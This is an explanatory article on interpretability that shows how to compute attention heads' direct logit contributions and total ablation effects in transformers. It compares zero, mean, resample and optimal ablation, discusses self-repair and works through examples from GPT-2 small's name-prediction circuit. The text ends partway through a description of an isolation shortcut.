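# Direct and indirect contributions of attention heads to next-token prediction, and how to read them against the diagonal

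## What a head's direct and indirect contributions are

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Most language models are transformers, which are neural networks built as a stack of layers. Inside those layers, small units called attention heads move information from one place in the text to another. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still study because its size is manageable, has 144 heads, and the largest GPT-2 has 1,200.

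Rushing and Nanda (2024) explain in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that a component, such as an attention head, can help a prediction by raising the score of the correct next token itself or by producing something that later components use. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how a transformer computes its scores.

### Logits

Just before computing probabilities, a transformer gives each token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Softmax then exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentiated logits, which yields probabilities that add up to one. If one token's logit rises by 1.0 and the others stay the same, the ratio of its probability to any other token's grows by a factor of about 2.7.

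Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so logits have no absolute scale (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). A claim like "this head adds 1.0 to the correct logit" therefore needs a baseline. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, and Rushing and Nanda do the same. Another option is to measure the difference between two tokens' logits, such as those for the correct name and an incorrect one.

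### The residual stream, and what reads from it and writes to it

The standard way of thinking about the inside of a transformer comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that runs to some hundreds of entries in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which is a representation of that token learned in training. Every layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Leaving aside constant terms, its final value at a position is

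$$x_{\text{final}} = \text{embedding} + \sum \text{head outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}.$$

A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights, which picks out some directions in the vector and ignores others. It "writes" by multiplying its result by another such matrix and adding the product to the stream. Because components only add to the stream, what one writes stays there unless a later one adds its negative.

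An attention head computes a query from the stream at the current position, and a key and a value from the stream at every position so far. The match between the query and each key determines how much weight that position gets. The head averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by its output matrix, and adds it to the stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine where the information comes from, while the values and output matrix determine what the head moves. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so each head's output can be considered separately. A head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions, a small fraction of the stream's.

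MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers alternate with the attention layers. An MLP layer reads the stream at one position, passes it through a large set of nonlinear neurons and writes the result back to the same position, so it moves no information between tokens. In most models it comes after the attention layer of its block, so its input includes what the heads in that block have just written. Some models, such as Pythia-1B, run the two in parallel, so a head's output first reaches an MLP in the next block.

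After the last layer, the final normalisation (commonly LayerNorm or RMSNorm, which differ in details) divides the stream by a number proportional to its overall size. The unembedding matrix then turns the result into logits. Each vocabulary token has its own direction in this matrix, and the more the stream points in that direction, the higher the token's logit.

The final stream is a sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each part and adding the results. So if we hold the scale of the final normalisation fixed, the logit is also a sum, with one term for each head, each MLP layer and the embedding. A head's term in that sum is its direct contribution, D.

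All of this assumes a single stream. Models with hyper-connections, a newer design, carry several streams in parallel, typically no more than four, and use learned weights to control how each layer reads from and writes to them. *GHC* (2026) reports that several recent large language models have adopted a simplified variant. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability techniques do not transfer directly to models with several streams. The sum above would need reworking before it could be used for such models.

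### An example of indirect help

Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace early on and ends with a second "Ada", and each name is one token. In small two-layer models without MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues found pairs of heads that complete such repeated sequences. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, so at "Lovelace" it writes information about the preceding "Ada". A head in the second layer, called an induction head, computes its keys partly from this information. Its query at the final "Ada" matches the key at "Lovelace", so it attends there and copies "Lovelace" forward as the prediction.

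The induction head raises the logit of "Lovelace" directly. The trace can reach the output only through the induction head, because it sits at an earlier position and the model doesn't include the stream at that position in the sum from which it computes this prediction. Without the trace, the induction head would have nothing to match. McGrath and colleagues state the general rule that only what a component writes at the position of the prediction can affect the logits directly, and that anything written elsewhere has to pass through at least one later attention head.

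A head can also help indirectly at a single position. It may write something at the final token that an MLP layer just above it turns into support for the right answer, and it may also write toward that answer directly. Most of the interest lies in heads that do some of both, and describing those requires definitions as well as an example.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

Each definition describes an intervention. Ablating a head means replacing its output, in the middle of a run, with something uninformative. In an ordinary run (the clean run), the correct token's logit is $c + r$, where $c$ is the head's own term and $r$ is the sum of all the other terms. Ablation changes the head's term to $c'$. Later components then receive a different residual stream, so their outputs may change too, and the sum of the other terms becomes $r'$. The outputs of earlier components and of the other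 heads in the same layer don't change, so any difference between $r$ and $r'$ comes from later components.

The direct effect is the drop in the logit when the replacement reaches the output but every later component produces the same output as in the clean run. The logit is then $c' + r$, so the drop is $c - c'$. If the replacement is unrelated to the text, $c'$ is usually close to zero, and the direct effect is about equal to the direct contribution D.

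To measure the indirect effect, we keep the head's own term in place and let the later components respond as if the head had been ablated. The logit becomes $c + r'$, so it falls by $r - r'$.

The total effect, T, is the loss when both happen, as they do in a plain ablation with no further meddling:

$$T = (c + r) - (c' + r') = (c - c') + (r - r').$$

A positive T means that the head was helping. (McGrath and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their total effects have the opposite sign.)

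The total effect here is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The two always add up in linear systems, but not always in nonlinear ones such as transformers. They do here because the head's own term and the later components' terms are combined only by addition at the end, however complicated the later components' response to the head. The final normalisation is an exception because its scale depends on the whole stream. An ablation changes that scale slightly, which rescales every term, so T − D only approximates the indirect effect.

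The indirect effect is the difference $r - r'$ because later components would contribute something to the correct token even if the head were absent. Only the part of their contribution that changes when the head is removed is due to the head. *Direct logit attribution*, a short note by Wendler (2024), splits the logits into what the head writes and what all later computation writes, and calls the second part the indirect effect, which attributes too much to the head.

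The distinction between direct and indirect contributions comes from causal mediation analysis. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. The drug's direct effect is its own action on the disease, and its indirect effect is the action of the aspirin on the disease. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) brought the method to language models in a study of gender bias, mainly in GPT-2.

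The meaning of "indirect effect" has shifted between papers. In the definitions above, which follow McGrath and colleagues, the head is the drug and the later components are the aspirin. Vig and colleagues changed the prompt, for instance from "the nurse said that" to "the man said that", and treated a head as the mediator, so the edit is the drug and the head is the aspirin. A head's indirect effect is then whatever the edit does through that head, including anything the head writes straight to the output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) likewise uses "indirect effect" for the change in the output after an intervention on a component, which is the total effect T as defined above.

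### Two invented cases

Suppose head A adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit, and its output also causes a later head to add 0.5. The rest of the model adds 2.0, so the clean logit is 3.5.

Head B also adds 1.0, and the rest of the model again adds 2.0, so the clean logit is 3.0. This model has a later head that adds nothing while head B is working. Ablating head B makes the later head add 0.6.

Assume that the replacement output contributes nothing of its own and that the scale of the final normalisation does not move. The three interventions then give these figures:

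| Intervention | Logit, head A | Loss, head A | Logit, head B | Loss, head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean run) | 3.5 | – | 3.0 | – |
| Only the head's own path changes | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Only the later head responds | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| Both | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Removing head A lowers the logit by 1.5, which is more than the head contributed directly. Removing head B lowers it by only 0.4. Head B's indirect effect is negative, because the later components' response to its absence raises the logit. This compensation is called self-repair, and a later head that compensates is called a backup head. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) calculates the repair for a whole group of heads in GPT-2 XL by subtracting the measured harm to the output from the direct contribution that the ablation removes. For head B, the same subtraction gives 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6.

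Neither a head's direct contribution nor its total effect is enough on its own to measure its importance. Heads A and B have equal direct contributions, but removing head A lowers the logit nearly four times as much as removing head B. Head B's total effect is only 0.4, although in the ordinary run it supplied a third of the logit and the backup head supplied nothing. A head would have the same total effect if it added 0.4 directly and influenced nothing later, or if it wrote nothing toward the answer but enabled a later head to add 0.4.

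Part of the trouble is that "important" can refer to what the intact model did or to what it could not have done without the head, and for head B the two answers differ. McGrath and colleagues raise the same problem in terms of responsibility. They ask whether credit belongs to the component that had the effect in the intact network or to the components that make up for it after an ablation, and they leave the question open.

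When McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, instead of single heads, in a model with 7 billion parameters, the total effect was smaller than the direct contribution in most layers, as it is for head B. This is surprising because ablation removes the direct contribution and also deprives later components of an input they had throughout training. One would probably expect some of them to work worse as a result, making the total effect at least as large as the direct contribution, as it is for head A. Head B's pattern requires the later parts of the model to do more for the right answer, or less against it, once an earlier part is ablated. It is hard to see what purpose this would serve, since ordinary use of a model never includes an ablation.

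## Computing the direct contribution

Computing a head's direct contribution takes one ordinary run of the model. During the run, the researcher stores the vector that each component adds to the residual stream at the position of the prediction. Direct logit attribution then converts each stored vector into the amount it adds to the correct token's logit. One run covers all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each head.

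### From the final stream to the logit

The final residual stream at that position is the sum $x = \sum_i c_i$, where each $c_i$ is the embedding or the output of a head or an MLP layer. Software usually computes an attention layer's output by joining its heads' results end to end and multiplying the combined vector by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that we get the same output by splitting this matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block, and adding the products. If the layer also adds a bias vector, the bias gets its own term in the sum because it belongs to no particular head.

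The stream then passes through the final normalisation. LayerNorm subtracts the mean entry $\mu$ from every entry, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the entries, multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the bias, and its $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the entries.

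The division by $\sigma$ is the only difficult step. We can subtract the mean and apply the gain to each $c_i$ separately, and the bias is a constant. But $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the components' sum, which is not the sum of their standard deviations. Direct logit attribution therefore holds $\sigma$ constant at its value from the clean run. McGrath and colleagues do this with RMSNorm, and *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does it with LayerNorm.

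The next step is to fold the gain into the unembedding. Let $u_y$ be the unembedding direction of the correct token $y$. Multiplying the stream's entries by $\gamma$ and then taking the dot product with $u_y$ gives the same number as multiplying the entries of $u_y$ by $\gamma$ beforehand. So we can define $w_y = \gamma \odot u_y$ once and use it for every component. The learned bias turns into a constant for each token, $b_y = \beta \cdot u_y$, plus the unembedding's own bias if it has one. The logit is then

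$$\text{logit}(y) = \frac{w_y \cdot x}{\sigma} + b_y = \sum_i \frac{w_y \cdot c_i}{\sigma} + b_y,$$

and the direct contribution of component $i$ is

$$D_i = \frac{w_y \cdot c_i}{\sigma}.$$

With LayerNorm, we first subtract from each $c_i$ the mean of its entries. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens library, avoids this step by adjusting the model's weights in advance so that every output has a mean of zero.

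This sum is exact. Because $\sigma$ is the number the model actually divided by, the contributions and the bias must add up to the model's logit, which gives a useful check on the code. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, ran this check on every prompt they studied and found a mean error of 0.045 for Qwen3-4B and 0.048 for SmolLM3-3B, two open models. They used 16-bit arithmetic, so rounding probably explains most of the error. A much larger error would suggest that the code had left out a component or a bias.

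### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries. Head A writes (2, 0), head B writes (1, 1) and an MLP layer writes (0, 1). These heads are unrelated to the invented pair above. The embedding and the biases are zero. The correct token's direction, with the gain folded in, is (1, −0.5), and we set the scale to 2 to keep the numbers round.

| Component | Output | Dot product with (1, −0.5) | Direct contribution |
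|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Head B | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| MLP layer | (0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Whole stream | (3, 2) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The contributions sum to 1.0, the logit we get from the whole stream. Head B writes a longer vector than the MLP layer does, but its second entry cancels half of what its first adds to the logit. An output of (1, 2) would contribute nothing, because it is at right angles to the token's direction. A head can therefore write a long vector to the final stream and still have a direct contribution of zero.

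### How much the fixed scale matters

The sum is exact for the clean run, but removing a head also changes $\sigma$, so the drop in the logit differs somewhat from D even if no other component's output changes.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the difference for every head in GPT-2 small. They subtracted a head's output from the final stream, recomputed LayerNorm and compared the resulting drop in the correct token's logit with D. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average gap was 49% of the average size of the exact drop (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In a version of the model they fine-tuned so that every LayerNorm divides by a constant, the gap was zero, as follows from the algebra.

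A gap of 49% sounds as if it would make D useless, but its source is quite specific. Write $\sigma'$ for the scale after the subtraction of the head's output $c$. Then

$$\text{exact drop} - D = w_y \cdot (x - c)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{1}{\sigma'}\right).$$

The gap is what all the other components contribute, multiplied by the relative change in scale. In one TransformerLens tutorial prompt, the correct name has a logit of about 18. If removing a head shrank the scale by 1%, the rescaling alone would raise this logit by about 0.18, much more than a direct contribution of 0.05. The logit difference between the correct and incorrect names in the same prompt is about 2.7, so the rescaling would change it by only about 0.03. D should therefore be a much better estimate for heads with large contributions, and for logit differences. Baroni and colleagues' formulas use the logit without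 subtracting a baseline, so their 49% may not carry over to the measures that most work on self-repair uses.

*READ* (2026), which deals with a video classifier, raises the more basic objection that a component's direct contribution can be nonzero even when the component has no effect on the logit. A component that writes exactly along the direction of the existing stream only makes the stream longer, and the normalisation removes the extra length. In the worked example, suppose that a single head wrote (0.3, 0.2) of the final stream (3, 2). Its direct contribution would be 0.1, but without it the stream would be (2.7, 1.8), which points the same way and would give the same logit after a real normalisation. *READ* proposes replacing the fixed direction with an average of the logit's gradient over the course of each block's update.

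The objection is right about what the logit is sensitive to, but D instead shows what makes up the logit the model actually produced.

### Which score to break down

The derivation so far breaks down one token's raw logit, so a head's contribution includes any amount it adds equally to every token's logit. Centring the logits removes that amount. This means subtracting the average of all the tokens' directions from $w_y$ and then proceeding as before. A head that adds 0.8 to the correct token's logit and 0.7 to the average logit then has a contribution of 0.1. McGrath and colleagues use the centred logit of the token that the model ranks highest, while Rushing and Nanda use that of the token that comes next in the text.

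If there is an obvious wrong answer $y'$, we can use the difference between the two logits instead, which means replacing $w_y$ with $w_y - w_{y'}$. In the worked example, let the wrong token's direction be (0.5, −0.5):

| Component | Correct token | Wrong token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head B | 0.25 | 0.0 | 0.25 |
| MLP layer | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

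The MLP layer lowers both tokens' logits equally, so it contributes nothing to the difference, and head A's contribution is halved. TransformerLens points out another advantage of using the difference. Training rewards a model for the log probability of the correct token, which is that token's logit minus a term that is the same for every token. That term cancels in the difference, so a breakdown of the logit difference also breaks down the difference in log probability.

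Whether it is good to lose the shared part depends on the question. Suppose the model has to choose between two names, and a head raises all names equally relative to words such as "the" and "them". The head contributes nothing to the logit difference between the two names, but it does contribute to a name's centred logit, because centring compares the name with the average token in the vocabulary, and most tokens would make no sense at that point in the text. The difference is better for studying how the model picks one name over the other. Centred logits are more practical for ordinary text, which usually has no single wrong answer to compare with. Either works for a plot against the diagonal, provided that D and T use the same one.

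### Names in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a task they call indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The next token should be "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", and the obvious wrong answer is "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

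The TransformerLens tutorial breaks this difference down for eight prompts, which are four sentences in two versions each, one with the first name as the giver and one with the second. The mean logit difference is 3.55, so the model typically assigns the correct name more than thirty times the probability of the other. The contributions also sum to 3.55.

Using both versions of each sentence matters because GPT-2 small is biased toward some names regardless of the sentence. With Dan and Sid, the difference is 1.72 when the answer is "Dan" and 5.28 when it is "Sid". The bias term of the final LayerNorm alone raises "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary". Averaging over the two versions cancels these biases because each name is the correct answer once and the wrong answer once.

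Most of the 144 heads contribute little. L9H6 and L9H9 (layer 9, heads 6 and 9, with layers and heads both counted from zero) contribute strongly toward the correct name, and L10H7 and L11H10 contribute strongly toward the wrong one. According to TransformerLens, L10H7 makes the wrong name seven times more likely, which corresponds to a direct contribution of about −1.9.

Wang and colleagues had found the same four heads with a different method. They replaced a head's output with its output on a similar sentence about three other people, without letting the change pass through any other head. The logit difference fell a lot for L9H6, L9H9 and a third head, L10H0, and rose a lot for L10H7 and L11H10. Their "direct" effect includes the MLP layers' responses to the change, which D leaves out. Both methods pick out the same four heads, which suggests that the MLP responses don't change these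 heads' effects much.

Wang and colleagues call L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 name movers because these heads attend to a name and copy it. On average, the heads put 59% of their attention on the correct name. To test the copying separately, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, passed it through a head's value and output matrices, and decoded the result. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. L10H7 and L11H10 behave similarly, except that they lower the logit of the name they attend to. It is unclear why training would produce such heads, but Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident, which would limit its losses when it is wrong.

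### Grouping and splitting the contributions

Because the contributions add, we can group them however we like. The tutorial first groups them by layer. Almost all of the improvement comes from attention layer 9, while attention layers 10 and 11 make the answer worse. Layer 10's total is negative even though the layer contains L10H0, one of the three name movers, because L10H7 and the layer's other heads outweigh it. Layer totals are quick to read, but a small total may mean either that the layer does little or that its heads' contributions cancel.

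Splitting further is possible too. An MLP neuron's contribution is its activation times the dot product of its output weights with $w_y$, divided by $\sigma$. A head's contribution divides according to the tokens from which it draws. If the head gives weight $a_t$ to position $t$, and the value there is $v_t$, then

$$D = \sum_t \frac{a_t \, (w_y \cdot W_O v_t)}{\sigma},$$

where $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) splits heads in this way to study how models recall facts. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up the terms over spans of the prompt, to see how much each of two pieces of input text contributes to the next token.

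*Steering Instruction Hierarchies* leaves the normalisation out of its derivation. On a single prompt, omitting $\sigma$ doesn't change the ranking of heads, because $\sigma$ divides every contribution by the same number, but omitting the gain can, because the gain scales some entries more than others. Unscaled contributions are also not in logits, so it makes no sense to subtract them from a total effect or plot them against one.

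When contributions are averaged over prompts, they still add up to the mean logit, but averaging can make a specialised head look inactive. For example, a head that adds 2.0 on one token in fifty and nothing elsewhere has a mean contribution of 0.04. Rushing and Nanda found that large direct contributions are concentrated on few tokens, and for part of their work they kept only the 2% of tokens on which a given head contributed most.

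The number of heads that account for the direct contribution also varies a lot. Gao and Gao gave Qwen3-4B a series of sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for a pleasant experience and "bar" for a bad one, followed by a new sentence to label. No head directly contributed more than 0.2 to the difference between the two labels' logits. When they switched the classes in the prompt so that the correct answer changed, it took 14 heads to account for half of the direct change and 46 to account for 80%. The short list of important heads in GPT-2 small is therefore no guide to how many heads will matter in a newer model on a different task.

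### The logit lens

Direct logit attribution often appears alongside a related method, the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the whole stream after some layer, as if the model stopped there. It gives the combined effect of everything written to the stream up to that layer, whereas direct logit attribution gives each component's contribution separately.

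If the components of the worked example write in the order head A, head B, MLP layer, and we keep the scale at 2, the logit lens gives 1.0, then 1.25, then 1.0. The differences between successive values are the direct contributions. The logit lens usually recomputes the scale at each layer to show what the model would predict from the partial stream, and the differences then no longer equal the direct contributions.

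On the names task, the logit lens shows no ability to tell the two names apart until about layer 7, then a large jump at attention layer 9 and a decline after it. It doesn't show which heads in layer 9 are responsible. The term "logit lens" is sometimes used for direct logit attribution too. McGrath and colleagues use it for a measure they apply to the output of one layer at a time, with the final scale fixed.

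### Work that earns no direct credit

To predict "Mary", GPT-2 small has to detect that "John" has already appeared twice. Wang and colleagues traced this to heads that operate at the second "John", several tokens before the end of the prompt. Like the first-layer head in the Ada Lovelace example, these heads make no direct contribution. Other heads write at the final position, but their output steers the name movers' attention away from "John". Their direct contribution is also small, although the name movers would often copy the wrong name without them.

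Direct accounting credits each part of the answer to the last component that wrote it, as Gao and Gao put it, so it can give little credit to the heads that collected the information. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that collect the matching labels from the examples sit in layers 21 to 29. On prompts with twelve examples, the correct label leads by 0.68. Attention layers 30 to 35 directly contribute 0.66 of this, and layers 21 to 29 contribute only 0.14, but the later layers mostly pass on what the earlier ones have collected. In a separate experiment, Gao and Gao gave one example a sentence of the opposite class, which lowered the correct label's lead by 1.80. Transferring only the outputs of twenty of the collecting heads from the altered prompt to the original one lowered it by 1.08. When they also kept the change from reaching the late attention and MLP layers, the drop was 0.39, so roughly two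 thirds of the effect of these heads went through later components.

A head's direct contribution can also overstate its effect. If a later component writes the negative of what the head wrote, the head keeps its full direct contribution and the later component gets an equal negative one, though together they leave nothing in the final stream. Janiak and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found heads in a four-layer model that consistently remove the output of earlier heads in this way. The direct contributions alone don't show whether the later component was responding to the head or would have written the same thing anyway. Finding out requires changing the head's output and rerunning the rest of the model.

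## Ablating a head and measuring the total effect

Measuring a head's total effect means running the model twice on the same text, once normally and once with the head's output replaced. Rushing and Nanda use the following procedure:

1. Run the model on the text and record the correct token's logit.
2. Run the model on an unrelated text of the same length and store the head's output.
3. Run the model on the original text again. At the head, swap in the stored output and let the rest of the model continue as usual.
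4. Record the correct token's logit again.

The total effect T is the logit with the head intact minus the logit with the head ablated. Rushing and Nanda subtract the other way round, so heads that help have negative values in their plots.

Each ablated run can start at the head's layer, because nothing before it changes. Ablating every head in turn is quick for a small model. Huang (2026) ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 200 short prompts, and the whole set of experiments took 199 seconds on one Apple processor without a graphics card. The total time rises quickly with model size, because larger models have more heads and each run takes longer.

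### Removing exactly one head

The replacement in step 3 is easy to get wrong in code because software usually applies one output matrix to all of a layer's heads together. Before that multiplication, each head of GPT-2 small has its own slice of 64 of the 768 entries. Afterwards, every entry can contain contributions from all twelve heads in the layer, so zeroing 64 entries of the layer's output removes a little of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

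Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences. Each test prompt lists four unrelated words and then repeats the first three, so the model should continue with the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the faulty and correct methods had a correlation of only 0.057. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001.

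The faulty code runs without an error, so catching the mistake takes a deliberate test. Huang checks that the intervention changes only the chosen head's slice and that switching it off restores the original output exactly. Another simple test is to replace a head's output with its own clean output, which should leave every logit unchanged.

Accuracy can fail to show an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of these copying prompts right, so an ablation could make the model much less confident without changing its accuracy. The model gets 0% on a set of addition problems, so its accuracy there can't fall any further. Huang therefore uses the log probability of the correct answer, which can change even when accuracy doesn't. The correct token's logit has the same advantage and is better for comparison with D, because log probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens.

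### Where in the text to replace the output

A head produces an output at every token position, but McGrath and colleagues replace only its output at the position of the prediction. This captures the whole direct effect but misses any contribution from the head's outputs at other positions. In the Ada Lovelace example, the first-layer head contributes through its output at "Lovelace". Replacing its output only at the final "Ada" would leave that contribution intact, and the total effect would be close to zero.

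If we replace the head's output at every position, the total effect includes this help. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) does this with mean ablation on 10,000 web documents, and *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) does it with zero ablation. Replacing the output at every position also takes less compute on ordinary text, because one ablated run gives a total effect for every token. If we ablate only at the position of the prediction, each token needs a separate run, since a replacement at one position also affects the predictions after it.

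The drawback is that the indirect effect then mixes two things. Later components may use what the head writes at the final position, or they may bring in what it writes at earlier ones. We can separate these by ablating the head only at the final position in one run and only at the earlier positions in another. The two losses needn't add up to the loss from ablating everywhere, because a later component may respond differently when both of its inputs change.

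### What to put in the head's place

There are four main choices of replacement:

| Ablation | Replacement | How normal it is for the model | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Heads hardly ever output it | One ablated run per text |
| Mean | The head's average output over many texts | Typical in size, but perhaps not an output the head ever produces | The same, after computing the average |
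| Resample | The head's output on another text | A real output, but in the wrong context | Several ablated runs per text |
| Optimal | A constant trained to do the least harm | No guarantee | One ablated run per text, after training a constant for each head |

Zero ablation, the simplest method, replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. The 2026 review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* credits its use on attention heads to Michel and colleagues, who tested the heads of the language model BERT in 2019. A vector of zeros contributes nothing to any logit, so the direct effect of the ablation exactly equals D if we hold the normalisation scale fixed.

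Setting a head's output to zero removes too much. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits that output into its average and a variation that depends on the text, and zero ablation removes both. Later components received the average throughout training, so they may work badly without it even if the head did nothing useful on this text. Zero ablation can also change the final normalisation scale a lot, which is one reason Rushing and Nanda advise against it.

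Mean ablation keeps a head's average output and removes only the variation around it, so its effect depends on which texts we average over. Every prompt in the names task calls for a name, so a name mover's average output over those prompts will probably still support names in general. Ablating with that average will only remove the head's preference for one name over another. Using an average over ordinary text should remove much more of what the head does.

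Resample ablation avoids artificial vectors by using outputs from other prompts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses it for this reason, and McGrath and colleagues call it "probably the most principled" option. But the replacement output carries information about the text it came from. If a name mover's replacement comes from a text about Sarah, the ablation removes support for "Mary" and adds support for "Sarah". Later components then receive a combination of signals that perhaps no real text would produce.

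The result also depends on which replacement text we draw. McGrath and colleagues average over 15 replacement prompts for each ablation. They found that the ablated layer's direct contribution fell to about zero on average but varied a lot between replacements. If T has a standard deviation of 0.3 across replacements, averaging 15 of them gives a standard error of about 0.08, which is small enough to measure a total effect of 1.0 but not one of 0.05. Averaging over many texts also reduces this noise, so a head's mean effect over a large dataset can be accurate even when its measured effects on single tokens aren't.

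Averaging the effects of many replacements can give a different result from replacing the output with its average. Suppose a head outputs +1 on half of all texts and −1 on the other half, and a later component adds 0.5 to the correct logit when it receives either value but not when it receives zero. Resampling always leaves this 0.5 in place, but mean ablation removes it because the head's mean output is zero.

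Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe these problems in terms of deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the component supplied about the text. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, because it misleads later components or puts them in a state that they never met in training. We usually want to measure only the deletion. Li and Janson therefore choose the constant that does the least harm on average:

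$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,L(M_a(x),\, M(x))\,\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's ordinary prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction when the component's output is $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. There is no formula for $a^*$, so they start from the mean output and improve it by gradient descent.

Zero, mean and resample ablation all do at least as much expected harm as replacing the component's output with the optimal constant $a^*$. In each case we choose the replacement without looking at the text, so the expected harm is an average over the constants we might have chosen, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. All of these methods, including optimal ablation, delete everything the component supplied about the text. Li and Janson therefore conclude that any harm beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing.

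This is a good argument if the question is how well the model could do without information from the head. For a comparison with D, though, the drawback is that optimal ablation selects the constant from which the rest of the model recovers best, and this constant may favour the right answer. On the names task, for example, it might support names in general. The total effect would then be small partly because the constant supplied some of what the head contributed, which would be hard to distinguish from compensation by later components.

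### How much the choice matters

Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the names task, using several methods. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Zero ablation therefore made a typical component look about nine times as important as optimal ablation did.

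The ablation method also changes how components rank. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with a reference ranking, which they got by replacing each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This replacement disturbs little except the information about who is who. The rank correlation with the reference was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean, 0.828 for resample and 0.907 for optimal ablation. These results measure how far the model's prediction moves in any direction, so an ablation that raises the correct logit also counts as harmful, and the exact ratios may not hold for T.

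Comparisons on newer models mostly remove several heads at once and measure accuracy, and the choice of ablation method seems to matter less in them. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and by 36.3% with mean ablation, and both figures varied by about six points between random samples of the data. But the rest of the paper uses zero ablation, presumably including the search for these heads, so the comparison doesn't show whether mean ablation would have picked the same five.

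Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed much larger sets of heads and MLP layers from Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models, and their conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), however, kept only selected heads of two Llama models active and found that accuracy varied more when zeros replaced the other heads than when averages did. Mean ablation worked less well in *Thinking Sparks!*, where it often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. None of these experiments measures the logit effect of a single head, so they're weak evidence about where heads would fall on a plot of T against D.

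Zero and mean ablation can give very different total effects for the same head. Suppose a head writes the same vector on every text, the vector adds 0.4 to the logit of "the", and no later component uses it. Where "the" is the correct token, D is 0.4. Zero ablation gives a total effect of 0.4, so the head falls on the diagonal. Mean ablation replaces the vector with an identical one, so T is zero and the head falls well below the diagonal, as it would if later components had fully compensated for the ablation.

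We can avoid this error by comparing $T$ with the change in the head's direct contribution, $c - c'$, instead of with $c$ alone. With resample ablation, $c'$ is usually close to zero, so Rushing and Nanda plot the original direct contribution. With mean or optimal ablation, it's safer to calculate $c'$ and subtract it.

### Isolating the direct and indirect effects

To measure only the direct effect, we could store the clean output of every later component and hold them fixed while we replace the head's output. This is called freezing the later components.

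There is a shortcut, because components only add to the residual stream. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, describe it in an appendix:

- **Direct effect:** Run the model normally. After the last layer, subtract the head's output from the stream and add the replacement. The later components never receive the replacement.
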